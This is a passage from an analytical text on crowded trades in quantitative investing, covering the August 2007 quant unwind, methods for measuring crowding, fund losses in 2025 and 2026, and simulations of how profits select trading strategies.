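The first paper used one price a day, which cannot show when the selling began. In the second, Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades in 1,500 American stocks from July to September 2007. They also simulated five portfolios based on well-known factors. Three bought stocks that were cheap relative to the company's accounting value, earnings or cash flow. The other two bought stocks with rising prices or rising earnings. Each portfolio held the top tenth of stocks by its factor and shorted the bottom tenth.

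The three cheapness portfolios had been losing since the start of July, while the other two gained. That alone proves little, because cheap stocks often do badly for months at a time, so Khandani and Lo also looked at which stocks people were trading. If funds were closing factor portfolios, trading should have been unusually heavy in stocks at either extreme of a factor, since funds own one end and short the other. For each day, they measured how much of the variation in trading between stocks could be explained by the stocks' factor rankings. The share had never passed 5% before July. It rose above 10% in early August and usually stayed above 5% through the autumn. Most of the variation still had other causes, but the timing fits a gradual unwinding that started weeks before the August losses.

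Trading had also become more expensive. By 26 July, the estimated price impact of a trade was about one and a half times its level on 2 July. A fund that planned its exit using estimates of price impact from the spring would have moved prices much further than it expected.

To find when the selling began, Khandani and Lo ran a faster version of the contrarian rule. Every five minutes it bought the tenth of stocks that had just fallen most and shorted the tenth that had just risen most. Like market making, this normally earns a small profit, but sustained selling turns it into a loss. The published version of the paper identifies two such episodes, a small one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a larger one from the opening of trading on 6 August until 1 p.m. In both, the selling seemed to start with financial companies and with portfolios that held stocks cheap relative to accounting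 value and shorted stocks with rising earnings.

With the second episode, the start moves from Tuesday to Monday, when the original daily rule made money. Many of that morning's price moves had reversed by the close. Shares in the mortgage insurer Radian opened at $23.27, fell as low as $17.44, and closed at $23.23. The five-minute rule lost money on Radian in 35 of the day's 76 periods, compared with about eight expected by chance. Radian tops the list of the 50 stocks on which the rule lost money most often. Bear Stearns and the lender Countrywide are also on the list, and both had serious mortgage troubles that summer. Credit news therefore probably accounts for some of the movement that Khandani and Lo attribute to an unwind.

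### Whether market makers withdrew

In their second paper, Khandani and Lo also add a cause missing from the first. They suspect that some of the fast-trading hedge funds that acted as market makers stopped trading on 8 August. Official market makers had to keep offering prices, but these funds could leave at any time. With fewer buyers, the same amount of selling would have moved prices further.

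The five-minute rule normally earned about 0.05% per period. It lost 0.01% per period on 6 and 7 August, then 0.19% on 8 August and 0.10% on 9 August. Over 76 periods, the loss on 8 August adds up to about 14% before any extra leverage. Yet the factor rankings explained no more of the trading on 8 and 9 August than earlier in the week. Selling had apparently not grown much, except in the portfolio based on rising prices, so Khandani and Lo infer that the capacity to absorb it had shrunk.

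They use a model to show how a market maker's profit depends on the time it holds a position. In simplified form, the expected profit after *q* periods is

$$\frac{1-\theta^q}{2} \;-\; K\rho\,\frac{1-\rho^q}{1-\rho}$$

in units of the variance of temporary price moves. The first term is the gain as these moves fade, and a higher *θ* means they fade more slowly. The second term is the loss from pressure that affects many stocks together. Here *ρ* measures how much of this pressure carries over from one period to the next, and *K* how strong it is and how unevenly it affects different stocks. Khandani and Lo illustrate the model with values that make *θ* equal to 0.5 and *K* about 3.1.

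| Persistence of the common pressure (*ρ*) | Profit after one period | Profit after many periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| 0.4 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

With mild persistence, a market maker loses at first but profits by waiting. At a persistence of 0.2, waiting reduces the loss without producing a profit, and at 0.4 it increases the loss. In the week of the losses, the effect of waiting depended on how long it lasted. On 8 August, positions that the fast rule held for an hour lost more than those it held for five minutes. But a daily contrarian portfolio based on that day's price moves lost 4.0% the next day and was 8.2% ahead after five days. Supplying liquidity was therefore very profitable for anyone who could survive the first day, which fast traders with high leverage were least able to do.

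The evidence that market makers withdrew is still weaker than the evidence for an unwind. Khandani and Lo never observed any market maker leaving, and a sudden increase in selling could produce similar losses. The timing also fits poorly, because their estimate of price impact, though already high, did not jump until Friday 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal and on the day prices recovered. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that buyers were scarce that week.

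### The unknown first seller

Nobody has publicly identified the fund that started the selling. Khandani and Lo think it was probably a firm that owned both mortgage-related investments and a quantitative stock portfolio. Two Bear Stearns credit funds had failed in June, and the hedge fund Sowood lost more than half its value in July. A firm with similar losses would have needed cash. It could not quickly sell mortgage securities, which had few buyers, but it could sell listed stocks within hours. Funds take several business days after a month ends to value their holdings, so managers may have learned the full extent of their July losses just before the selling began.

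Several managers may instead have independently decided to borrow less because the credit markets looked dangerous, in which case no lender forced the first sale. Khandani and Lo say they cannot distinguish the two explanations. Kane and Enos's American positions had been doing badly since April, so they add a third possibility, that poor results led large firms to move money out of quantitative stock strategies even if they did not need cash.

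A comparison with August 1998 suggests why trouble in credit markets could spread to these strategies in 2007. Russia defaulted on its government bonds on 17 August 1998, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million in one day that week. Highly leveraged bond funds were selling to meet margin calls, much as stock funds did in 2007, but the contrarian rule's returns showed no sign of stress in August or September 1998.

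Khandani and Lo give three reasons for the difference. In 1998, fewer firms combined bond and stock strategies, less money was invested in the stock strategies, and the funds that used them probably borrowed less. All three are plausible, but two episodes are too few to tell which mattered most. As evidence for the first, they note that the returns of multi-strategy funds were much more closely correlated with those of other kinds of hedge fund after 2000 than before. The correlation could also have risen because all these funds owned more stocks.

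All the evidence about the week is partly indirect. The simulations leave out trading costs and use far simpler rules than real funds did, and the hedge fund database omits many of the firms in the news. Khandani and Lo wrote in 2007 that some insiders already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the people involved may not have understood it at the time. Insiders did also point to forced selling. Time quoted a working paper in which AQR's Cliff Asness gave the size of the price moves as the first reason to blame forced selling rather than bad stock picking. Size alone would not settle the question, but large losses in a calm market, confined to the stocks these funds held and followed by a quick reversal, are hard to explain any other way. There is therefore good evidence that the unwind happened, but explanations of what caused it are informed guesses.

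### Copying, shared data and leverage

Khandani and Lo describe an imaginary strategy, with no merit, that buys every stock with an odd identification number and shorts every stock with an even one. If several large funds followed it and one of them quickly closed its portfolio, the others would still all lose money. Only the overlap between their positions matters, not whether they copied one another or had the same idea independently.

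The losses therefore can't show how the funds came to hold similar stocks. The funds may have copied one another directly or relied on the same data and risk models. In 2007 the similarity extended well beyond hedge funds. 130/30 funds, which hold $130 of stocks and short $30 of others for every $100 invested, had attracted about $75 billion, and many used the same commercial software as market-neutral funds.

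The best evidence that funds did not need to copy one another's rules to lose money together comes from Kane and Enos, who compared their portfolio with a simulated strategy that bet on three-day reversals in large companies. The two used different signals and holding periods, and the correlation between their daily returns was only 18% from January to July 2007. In the first half of August it rose to 84%. The August figure covers only 11 trading days, and four extreme ones dominate it, so its exact value means little. But it does show that some overlap in stocks was enough for a fund to suffer from the unwind, even if its strategy was not a near-copy of the one that others were closing.

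Public research probably accounts for much of that overlap. All five factors in the second paper came from academic journals, and they were enough to detect the unusual trading. Anyone who adopts a published factor is copying a journal rather than a rival, so no secrecy agreement between firms could have prevented it. *Misplaced Anxiety?*, by the quantitative fund manager Acadian, distinguishes crowding from the losses that funds share when a common factor does badly. In August 2007, however, the funds' own selling caused much of the loss.

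Overlap determined which funds lost money, but leverage did more to determine how much they lost. The contrarian rule had already been in print for eight years when the bond market's fire sales of August 1998 did it no visible harm. In 2007, with leverage of 2 to 1, it lost just under 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth, which a fund could survive without selling anything. At 8 to 1, the same price moves took more than a quarter of a fund's capital, and its lenders could force it to sell. If every fund had borrowed less, the price moves would also have been smaller, because fewer funds would have had to sell.

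Copying may still have contributed to the leverage. Each new competitor lowered the strategy's return, and funds then borrowed more to restore it, relying on volatility figures that made the strategy look safe. If copying did contribute, it worsened the losses both by putting more money into the same stocks and by giving funds a reason to borrow more to hold them. Khandani and Lo's figures cannot show how large the second effect was, because smaller price steps and calmer markets also lowered the return in those years.

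## How crowding is measured and whether firms learned to avoid it

Before August 2007, no fund could tell how many others held the same positions. Researchers have since tried to measure this, but they first had to decide what to measure, because investors' total holdings of a stock don't change when some funds buy it. If momentum funds buy $1 billion of a stock, other investors must sell them $1 billion of it.

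Crowding can only describe a group of investors within the market. A stock becomes more crowded when similar investors buy it from a varied mix of sellers, because the new owners are more likely to want to sell at the same time. Bouchaud defines crowded strategies as those that lead to correlated trades. Few researchers can observe who made which trade, so most look for indirect evidence in holdings, prices or the flow of orders.

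### Counting the stocks that portfolios share

Gualdi, Cimini and colleagues (2016), in *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk*, used the quarterly holdings reports of large investors in the United States from 1999 to 2013. If *A<sub>is</sub>* is 1 when institution *i* owns stock *s* and 0 when it does not, the overlap between institutions *i* and *j* is the number of stocks they both own:

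$$o_{ij} = \sum_s A_{is}A_{js}$$

Large portfolios overlap even if their managers have nothing in common. If two funds each choose 100 stocks at random from 1,000 equally popular ones, they will share about 10, and an overlap of 50 would be extremely unlikely. But if one of the funds holds 500 stocks, chance alone produces an overlap of about 50. Some stocks are also so popular that almost everyone owns them. Gualdi and colleagues therefore compared each pair's overlap with what would be expected in a randomized network that preserved, on average, the number of stocks each institution owned and the number of owners each stock had. They linked two institutions only if chance would almost never produce so large an overlap.

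At the end of 2006, 1,293 institutions had 93,602 of these links, or about 145 each. The average had been rising for several years. It peaked a few months before stock prices began to fall in the financial crisis, dropped sharply in 2008, and by the end of 2013 had returned to a level last seen in 2007. Because the data include only one large crisis, Gualdi and colleagues avoid strong claims about prediction. The number of links per hedge fund, however, stayed roughly constant, although more hedge funds had links after 2004. The measure would therefore have given little warning of the quantitative funds' losses in August 2007.

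One likely reason is that the holdings reports omit short positions. A simple count of shared stocks also gives a holding worth 0.1% of a portfolio the same weight as one worth 10%.

Brown, Howard and Lundblad (2022), in *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk*, also used holdings reports but accounted for how hard each position would be to sell. One of their measures divides the value of hedge funds' holdings in a stock by the stock's average daily trading volume. In an early version of the study, which Swedroe (2019) summarizes, the average rose from 18 days of volume in 2004 to 26 in 2016. If the funds together sold a tenth of each day's volume, selling 26 days' worth would take about a year.

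The most crowded fifth of stocks by this measure returned 11.3% a year, compared with 8.5% for the least crowded fifth. The crowded stocks also had abnormal losses in 2008, most of which reversed in 2009, and funds that held more of them lost more in the crisis. A firm that avoids crowded stocks may therefore give up some return in ordinary years. Bouchaud similarly argues that the stock market's high average return compensates investors for the risk that everyone sells at once. On this view, crowding is often unavoidable, and investors should ask whether they are earning enough for the risk.

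### Stocks that move together

In *Comomentum*, Lou and Polk (2022) infer crowding from prices. When momentum traders buy a portfolio of recent winners, they push up all of those stocks at about the same time, so stocks of unrelated companies begin to move together.

At the end of each month, Lou and Polk rank stocks by their returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month, and select the top and bottom tenths. They take each stock's weekly returns for the year and remove the part that its industry, the overall market, company size and cheapness can explain. Then they correlate the remainder, *e<sub>i</sub>*, with the average remainder of the other stocks in the same tenth, *e<sub>−i</sub>*. For the *N* winners, the measure is

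$$C_{\text{winners}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{corr}(e_i,\,e_{-i})$$

Comomentum is the average of this figure and the corresponding one for the losers. From 1965 to 2011 it averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. These are weak correlations. At 0.092, the rest of the group accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a stock's remaining return, and at 0.241 it accounts for about 6%.

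Comomentum nevertheless predicted momentum returns well. A momentum portfolio earned about 13 percentage points less in the year after the most crowded fifth of months than in the year after the least crowded fifth, and another 13 points less in the second year. This fits Stein's argument that too many momentum traders push prices too far. Before 1965, when institutions owned little of the stock market, comomentum did not predict momentum returns. In more recent data, the relationship was much stronger among stocks that institutions owned heavily. Both findings suggest that professional trading was responsible for the relationship.

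For value strategies, high correlation among cheap stocks predicts higher returns, although high correlation is a bad sign for some other strategies. Buying cheap stocks makes them less cheap, so value investors can see the opportunity shrink.

Comomentum reflects the crowd's effect on prices rather than the amount of money it has invested. It rose only slightly over decades when far more money went into momentum strategies, probably because each dollar moved prices less as trading became easier. It also doesn't distinguish buying from selling, and rose in 2008, for example, when investors were selling financial stocks together. Because Lou and Polk calculate it from a year of returns, it may show that a strategy is vulnerable but can't show which week an unwind will begin.

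### Orders that match a signal

In *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding*, Volpati and colleagues looked for a strategy's effect on trading itself. They first calculated the orders a momentum fund would be expected to send. Rebuilding the portfolio every day would be too expensive, so they assumed the fund moves gradually toward its ideal holdings over several months. The expected order each day is the change in this gradually adjusted target since the day before.

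They compared these orders with the imbalance between impatient buyers and impatient sellers. Each trade has one of each side, but usually one of the two was in more of a hurry. If the price was above the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, the buyer accepted the seller's price, and the trade counts as a purchase. For each stock and day, the imbalance is

$$I = \frac{\text{purchases} - \text{sales}}{\text{purchases} + \text{sales}}$$

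With 600 purchases and 400 sales, *I* is 0.2.

The data covered about 1,600 American stocks from 2011 to 2018. The correlation between expected momentum orders and the imbalance was a little over 1% in size, too large to be chance, but it had the wrong sign. On days when momentum funds should have been buying, there were slightly more impatient sellers. Volpati and colleagues concluded that the funds mostly use limit orders and wait for sellers. They had good evidence. The queue of waiting buy orders was longer on those days, and a separate database of large institutional orders, which records who was buying whatever type of order they used, showed a correlation with the expected sign.

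The correlation for momentum grew after 2012 in the market-wide data. The institutional database, which ends in 2014, showed no clear trend. The results for value and company size were weaker and too noisy to show whether crowding had increased.

The paper's abstract describes momentum as explaining 1–2% of order flow. It explains much less in the usual statistical sense, because a correlation of 1.2% accounts for about 0.014% of the variance. But a momentum fund's profit is also tiny compared with daily price changes. The correlation between the fund's holdings and daily returns, which measures its profit, was about 0.1%. The correlation between its expected orders and the same day's returns, which reflects price impact, was about 0.2%. Roughly half of that is a cost to the fund, enough by this estimate to use up the whole profit. Volpati and colleagues add that other versions of momentum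 were less crowded and still made money. They work for the fund manager CFM, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

This method only works if the researcher can guess the strategy. It would miss a crowd of funds using the same secret signal, as well as funds that hold identical portfolios but are not currently trading. In *Crowded trades, market clustering, and price instability*, van Kralingen, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2020) avoid the guesswork by measuring how much any two investors' trades in a stock overlap. They found that this overlap affected a stock's most extreme price changes, especially large rises, which are dangerous for funds that have sold the stock short. However, such detailed trading records are usually available only to regulators and exchanges.

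### Losses in 2025 and 2026

All of these studies appeared after 2007, so firms now have much better ways to notice crowding. But they have still lost money in crowded trades several times since mid-2025. The table gives average results, mostly Goldman Sachs estimates for its hedge fund clients.

| Period | Quantitative stock funds | Stock pickers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June to 25 July 2025 | −4.2% | no similar losses |
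| First half of January 2026 | about −1% | – |
| 22 June to early July 2026 | about −3.1% | −2.2% |
| October 2026 | −3.6% | −3.5% |

The losses in the summer of 2025 most resemble those of 2007, because they affected quantitative funds while American stocks rose by about 8%. In *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), MSCI, which sells risk models to investors, tries to explain the losses using the returns on common factors. It found that heavily shorted and volatile stocks rose, while profitable companies and recent winners did poorly. Many quantitative funds bet against the first group and own the second. Over the two months, several of these factors moved about twice as far as MSCI's model had forecast, or further.

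Combinations of factors made the losses worse. For example, stocks that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Of the most heavily shorted fifth of American stocks, 84% had at least one of six other traits that strengthened the effect of heavy shorting, so a fund that shorted many of these stocks could hardly have avoided the added losses.

MSCI also tracked how closely stocks at the extremes of each factor moved together, much as Lou and Polk did. The correlation fell for four factors during the period, which MSCI interprets as a partial unwind of crowded positions. But when funds close similar positions at the same time, those stocks should move together more while the selling lasts, as happened in 2008. MSCI's correlations also cover the previous 63 trading days, so they may have fallen partly because the turbulent days of April 2025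 were dropping out of the calculation. The reversal in late July is better evidence of an unwind, because several of the factors turned around just as the funds reportedly recovered some of their losses.

Quantitative funds had another round of losses in October 2025 and a smaller one in January 2026. UBS put the January loss at 2.8% for funds focused on American stocks, according to Hedgeweek (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Goldman attributed the losses to crowded trades, bets against volatile stocks, and unusual moves in individual companies. Most of the losses came from short positions, as in 2025.

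In the summer of 2026, quantitative funds and stock pickers both lost money, but on different positions. Reuters journalists Mackenzie and Cooper reported in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that quantitative funds' average gain for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July. These funds had bet against some of the most crowded parts of the market, while stock pickers were hurrying to sell AI-related stocks that had earlier made them money.

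The October 2026 losses were broader. It was the first month since Goldman's records of hedge fund performance began in 2016 in which stock pickers and quantitative funds both lost more than 3%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. On 15 October alone, stock pickers lost 0.9%, and quantitative and multi-strategy funds lost about 1% each. Goldman found no days between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025 on which all three groups lost more than 0.8%, but it found three in 2026: 4 February, 28 July and 15 October. These daily figures come from a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026).

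If such days had been equally likely throughout, the chance of all three occurring in 2026 would be about 1 in 500. This figure overstates the evidence, because Goldman may have chosen the 0.8% threshold after seeing the losses, and large losses tend to cluster in volatile markets. The three groups also overlap, since multi-strategy funds employ both stock pickers and quantitative teams. Still, quantitative funds and stock pickers clearly had more in common in 2026 than investors in both would have wanted.

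Chinese quantitative funds did worse. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in one broker's data, all six types of fund without short positions lost more than 10% in October. Most of that loss came from the market's fall, as China's main index had its worst month in over a decade. But all six types also trailed the indexes they try to beat, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and market-neutral funds lost 3% to 5%. A market-neutral fund earns roughly the difference between its own stocks and the market, so both results show that the stocks many funds chose did worse than the market in the same month.

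Crowding is a plausible reason for the October losses. The money in Chinese quantitative funds had more than doubled in less than a year, to over 2.6 trillion yuan, according to *Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October’s AI Selloff* (2026). But one month of losses isn't enough to distinguish crowding from a shared bet on technology stocks. Some of these funds were still far ahead of their indexes for the year.

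### Copied algorithms and shared themes

If losses come from firms using the same algorithms, quantitative funds should lose together while other investors do not. This happened in August 2007 and in the summer of 2025, but funds that had independently chosen the same published factors would also have lost together. If losses come from firms with different methods betting on the same theme, all of those firms should lose when the theme fails. October 2026 fits this second pattern much better. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that hedge funds were net sellers of a group of about 100 AI-related stocks on each of the five trading days from 8 to 14 October. Those sales reversed all their net purchases since early 2025.

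Firms could choose these stocks for different reasons. A stock picker might buy a chipmaker after studying its customers, while a momentum fund would buy it because its price had risen. The stock picker's purchases help raise the price, which makes the momentum fund more likely to buy, even if neither firm knows the other's method. Trend-following funds, which mostly trade futures on whole markets rather than individual stocks, also had their worst week in two years during the sell-off (Hedgeweek, *Trend-following hedge funds suffer worst week since 2024 amid tech sell-off*, 2026). Bruno Schneller, whose firm Erlen Capital Management invests in hedge funds, told Reuters that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme" even where portfolios looked very different.

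A firm can keep its code secret and still end up in the same trades as other firms. To measure how much copied signals added to the October losses, a researcher would need the funds' positions and would have to check whether the funds still lost money at the same time after removing the effect of AI-related stocks.

### Whether the lesson of 2007 lasted

October 2026 was worse than August 2007 when measured over the whole month, though the comparison depends on the period chosen. An index of market-neutral stock funds lost 0.39% in August 2007, while the research firm PivotalPath's market-neutral index lost 2.48% in October 2026, its worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. The S&P 500 fell only 0.87% that month.

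Losses over a few days were much larger in 2007 than in 2025 or 2026. Kane and Enos's portfolio lost 8% in two days, and Goldman's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week. The average quantitative fund lost about 1% on 15 October 2026, and the 4.2% loss in 2025 took almost eight weeks. Part of the difference is that averages hide the worst funds' losses. But the 2007 losses were also sudden and largely reversed within the month. The recent losses were slower, and those of October 2026 had not reversed by the end of the month.

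Lower leverage could explain why recent losses were less violent. Khandani and Lo thought leverage between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 was common at market-neutral quantitative funds in 2007. Goldman's hedge fund clients averaged 2.9 to 1 in June 2025. At 2.9 to 1, the contrarian rule would have lost about 10% in the three worst days of August 2007, compared with 27% at 8 to 1. However, Goldman's average includes many funds that never borrowed much, and hedge fund leverage is near its record high in Federal Reserve data. Firms rarely publish their leverage or risk limits, so there is no good public evidence that quantitative funds in particular became more cautious.

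Funds cut their positions quickly when they lose money. In October 2026, the net leverage of Goldman's clients (long positions minus short positions, divided by capital) fell by 4.2 percentage points to 73.4%, the largest monthly fall since March. This is weak evidence about market-neutral funds, whose net leverage is always close to zero. Fast selling protects the first fund to sell at the expense of the others, as it did in 2007. Forced selling still happens. Hedgeweek's *Asia hedge funds hit by AI selloff* reports that margin calls forced hedge funds in Asia to sell.

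The clearest change since 2007 is that firms can learn more about crowding. MSCI sells a crowding score for common factors, and Goldman tells its clients which trades are popular. Firms may have good reasons to ignore these warnings. After the bad week in October, Goldman's stock pickers were still up 14.3% for the year. A manager who had avoided AI-related stocks would probably have missed much of that gain and might have lost investors before the sell-off. Each firm also bears only part of the cost of adding to the crowd. Better measurement could make an unwind faster, because firms that follow the same crowding score may all sell on the same day.

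## How profits select strategies and firms

A manager can be right to avoid a crowded trade and still see the firm shrink, because next year's capital depends largely on this year's profit. When this happens at many firms, the share of the market's money invested in each strategy changes, even if no firm changes its trading rules.

### Who profits from whom

If strategies are like species, some of them must feed on others. To work out which, Farmer assumes that prices move in proportion to traders' net orders. The average profit that trader A makes from trader B's activity is then proportional to

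$$\rho(B_{\text{today}},\,A_{\text{yesterday}}) - \rho(B_{\text{today}},\,A_{\text{today}})$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two traders' positions. For traders who change their positions every day, this matches the earlier point about momentum: A gains if B takes up the same positions a day later and loses if both take them at once. In the model, a trend follower who looks back ten days can profit from rivals who look back twenty, but one who looks back thirty loses money.

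Traders' own price impact also reduces their profits, and in Farmer's model it makes them lose money as a group to the market maker. Their capital would dwindle to nothing without dividends or new money from people who trade for reasons other than profit, such as reducing a risk. Farmer compares these people to plants, which bring energy into an ecosystem, and speculators to animals.

Economists had long argued that competition for profit makes markets efficient, meaning that prices already reflect all available information. Behavioral economists replied that fear and greed move prices too. In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Lo (2004) tried to reconcile the two views by treating markets as evolving populations. In *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order*, Lo (2011) describes investors as intelligent but fallible people who learn from a changing environment. In this view, markets are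 usually competitive, but their efficiency varies over time. Khandani and Lo therefore expect cycles in which capital leaves a crowded strategy, returns improve for those who stay, and the better returns attract capital again.

This hypothesis is hard to test because almost any history of returns fits it. But it allows for cases that are hard to explain with the simplest theory of efficient markets. Farmer and Geanakoplos show how strongly two trading signals from Prediction Company correlated with stock prices two weeks later, between 1975 and 1998. One signal's correlation fell from about 14% to 4%, which was still enough to trade on profitably. The company had built the signals on data from 1991 onward and only later tested them on earlier years, so overfitting can't explain the strong start. Data for the other signal became available in 1983, when reporting rules changed, and the signal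 then grew stronger for more than a decade.

### Three strategies in a simulated market

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, by Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, simulates a small market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from its past dividends and hold more of it when it looks cheap. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders buy and sell mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying when the stock is cheap. Each step of the simulation represents roughly one day.

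In one set of runs, Scholl and colleagues tried many different divisions of capital among the strategies, holding each division constant while they recorded every strategy's average return. Each strategy tended to do best when it had little of the capital. All three earned the same return, 2.05% a year, when noise traders had about 43% of the capital, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. That was barely more than the 2% from holding the stock.

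The table shows how returns change, in percentage points, when one strategy's share of the capital rises by one percentage point near the balance.

| Effect on the return of | More noise trading | More value investing | More trend following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Extra capital always hurts the strategy that receives it, and trend followers suffer most. It helps the other two strategies, because any move away from the balance creates pricing errors that they can exploit. These effects change with how capital is divided among the strategies. When value investors hold 55% of the capital, more trend following lowers their return, while more value investing still raises the trend followers' return. Trend followers then become predators of value investors, although neither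 group has changed its rule. A strategy's success in one year is therefore a poor guide to how it would do after everyone moved money into it.

In other runs, the strategies reinvested their profits for 200 simulated years. Averaged over many runs, capital mostly moved toward the balance, but individual runs wandered widely, and their shares of capital were often more than 20% away from it after 200 years. Scholl and colleagues then varied how strongly capital responded to profit, from a tenth to three times the normal rate. This had little effect on how fast capital approached the balance, since moving money faster doesn't help much when the profits that direct it are mostly luck. Changing the amount of random trading had a large effect, because it changed how well profits reflected which strategy was better.

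The wandering also affected prices. In one 200-year run, the division of capital accounted for 79% of the variation in the stock's volatility. Prices were most turbulent when value investors suddenly lost much of their capital while trend followers still had plenty. These sudden losses probably stem partly from the model's settings, which give value investors a leverage limit eight times that of the other two groups. The model has no new strategies and no firms that copy one another, so it isolates the effect of capital movements.

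### How long it takes for profits to reveal skill

The random element in profits explains why capital moves so unreliably toward better strategies. A strategy's t-statistic is approximately

$$t \approx S\sqrt{T}$$

where *S* is the yearly Sharpe ratio and *T* the number of years. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 therefore takes (2/*S*)² years.

| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
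| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2 months |

Checking the results every day doesn't shorten these times. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, the average daily gain is about 6% of the standard deviation of daily returns, so one day's result is almost no evidence of whether the strategy works. After 250 days the t-statistic is 1, the same as if the firm had checked only once, at the end of the year. Firms learn faster by making more independent bets, which raises the Sharpe ratio. A high-frequency firm that makes thousands of small trades a day may know within weeks whether a new rule works, while a fund that buys cheap stocks may need longer than its founder's career to find out.

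Daily results are much better at measuring risk. A year of them is enough to estimate ordinary volatility to within about 5%, but not to estimate the risk of an unwind that has not happened yet.

It takes even longer to find out which of two good strategies is better. Scholl and colleagues calculate that an investor would need about 400 years to confirm that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 beats a stock index with a ratio of 0.5. The time depends on the correlation between their returns, *r*. If the two are equally volatile, it is 800 × (1 − *r*) years, which gives 400 years at a correlation of 0.5 and 80 years at 0.9. Near-copies are easier to rank because most of the luck affects both, but 80 years is still longer than almost any firm lasts.

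These times also assume that the strategy keeps working. Suppose its Sharpe ratio starts at 1 and halves every two years, which is typical of the short-term signals discussed earlier. The expected t-statistic then peaks at about 1.1 after three and a half years. Reaching 2 would require a starting ratio of more than 1.8. Many useful strategies must therefore come and go without producing good statistical evidence that they worked, and a firm that waited for such evidence would miss them.

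A firm that doesn't wait will adopt some worthless rules. Farmer calls this the "millionth monkey" problem, and says that if a researcher tests 20 worthless strategies on four years of data, the odds are good that at least one will look profitable by two standard deviations. The chance is actually about 37% if the strategies are independent, though it is 90% with 100 strategies. If none of the roughly 8,500 active hedge funds had any skill, about 190 would still pass the same test by chance.

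Investors' caution adds to the delay. Farmer and Geanakoplos estimate that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of live trading, on top of the first four years of data, to build a record good enough to raise money. By then, a strategy whose alpha halves every two years has lost 94% of it. Farmer calculates that a fund growing 25% a year from profits alone needs about 30 years to turn $1 million into $1 billion, compared with ten years if it attracts enough outside money to double annually.

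A firm can shorten the wait by testing a rule on old data, at the risk of overfitting. Farmer and Geanakoplos also suggest looking for more direct evidence. For example, an investor could judge whether a new mortgage security is underpriced by studying how individual loans performed in the past, instead of waiting years for the security's own returns.

### Which funds close

Hedge fund closures have been rare, which suggests that poor returns do not quickly eliminate firms. HFR (2026) reported 287 closures in 2025, well below the 406 of 2024, which was already the lowest number since 2004. Closures rose to 129 in the first quarter of 2026 and then dropped to 70 in the second, according to *Hedge Fund Launches Fell to an Estimated 100 in the Second Quarter*. In that second quarter, the best tenth of funds in HFR's main index gained 31.6% on average and the worst tenth lost 8.7%. With more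 than 8,000 funds active and only 70 closing, most funds that did badly evidently stayed open, at least for a while.

Entry varies more, with investors and managers starting 166 funds in the first quarter of 2026 and only 100 in the second. HFR's president, Kenneth Heinz, attributed the fall in launches and closures to market volatility and said that investors were favoring large, established managers. Fewer new variants therefore appeared while few old ones were disappearing. These counts cover every type of hedge fund and omit proprietary firms, so they are only a rough guide to quantitative trading. They also count funds rather than firms, and a firm can close one fund and keep running its others.

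Funds that start with more money are much more likely to survive. Goldman Sachs found that 84% of funds that start with at least $1 billion survive for five years, compared with under half of those that start with $25 million (*Hedge Fund Start-Ups Faced the Toughest Fundraising in Years*, 2026). That works out to about 3% of the larger funds closing each year on average, and at least 13% of the smaller ones.

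Skill may explain part of the gap, because managers with better records can raise more money. But operating costs would produce a gap even if skill were equal. New funds charged an average management fee of 1.26% in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $1 billion fund collects $12.6 million a year, while a $25 million fund collects $315,000, which would barely pay for one experienced programmer and some data. A small fund with a good strategy can therefore close after two unlucky years, while a large one can cover its costs with fees until its luck improves.

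Investors' preference for size also affects which firms get started. *Hedge Fund Start-Ups Faced the Toughest Fundraising in Years* reports that only one hedge fund launched with more than $1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 12 in 2005, while Millennium recently raised $22 billion. Geoffrey Lauprete, a former chief investment officer of the quantitative firm WorldQuant, dropped plans for a new firm and joined Point72 to lead its quantitative business. Jain Global, founded by a former Millennium executive, returned its outside investors' money and now manages money only for Millennium. In such cases, people and their strategies survive inside a larger organization. That organization's methods of hiring and controlling risk spread with its capital, whether or not they caused its growth.

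If some managers are really better, last year's winners should tend to win again, but noise hides much of this persistence even when skill never changes. Persistent performance is therefore not clearly a better sign of skill than survival. Suppose two funds are equally volatile, their returns are independent, and their true Sharpe ratios are 1 and 0.5. The better fund will be ahead about 64% of the time after one year, 73% after three years, and 87% after ten. Across a population of funds whose true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between one year's results and the next would be only 0.2.

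Money flows weaken persistence further, because in Berk and Green's model good managers end up running larger funds without earning higher returns for their investors. A lack of persistence is therefore poor evidence that managers lack skill. Selection for skill could appear mainly in how much money each manager controls, rather than in returns.

### How leverage can rise though no firm raises it

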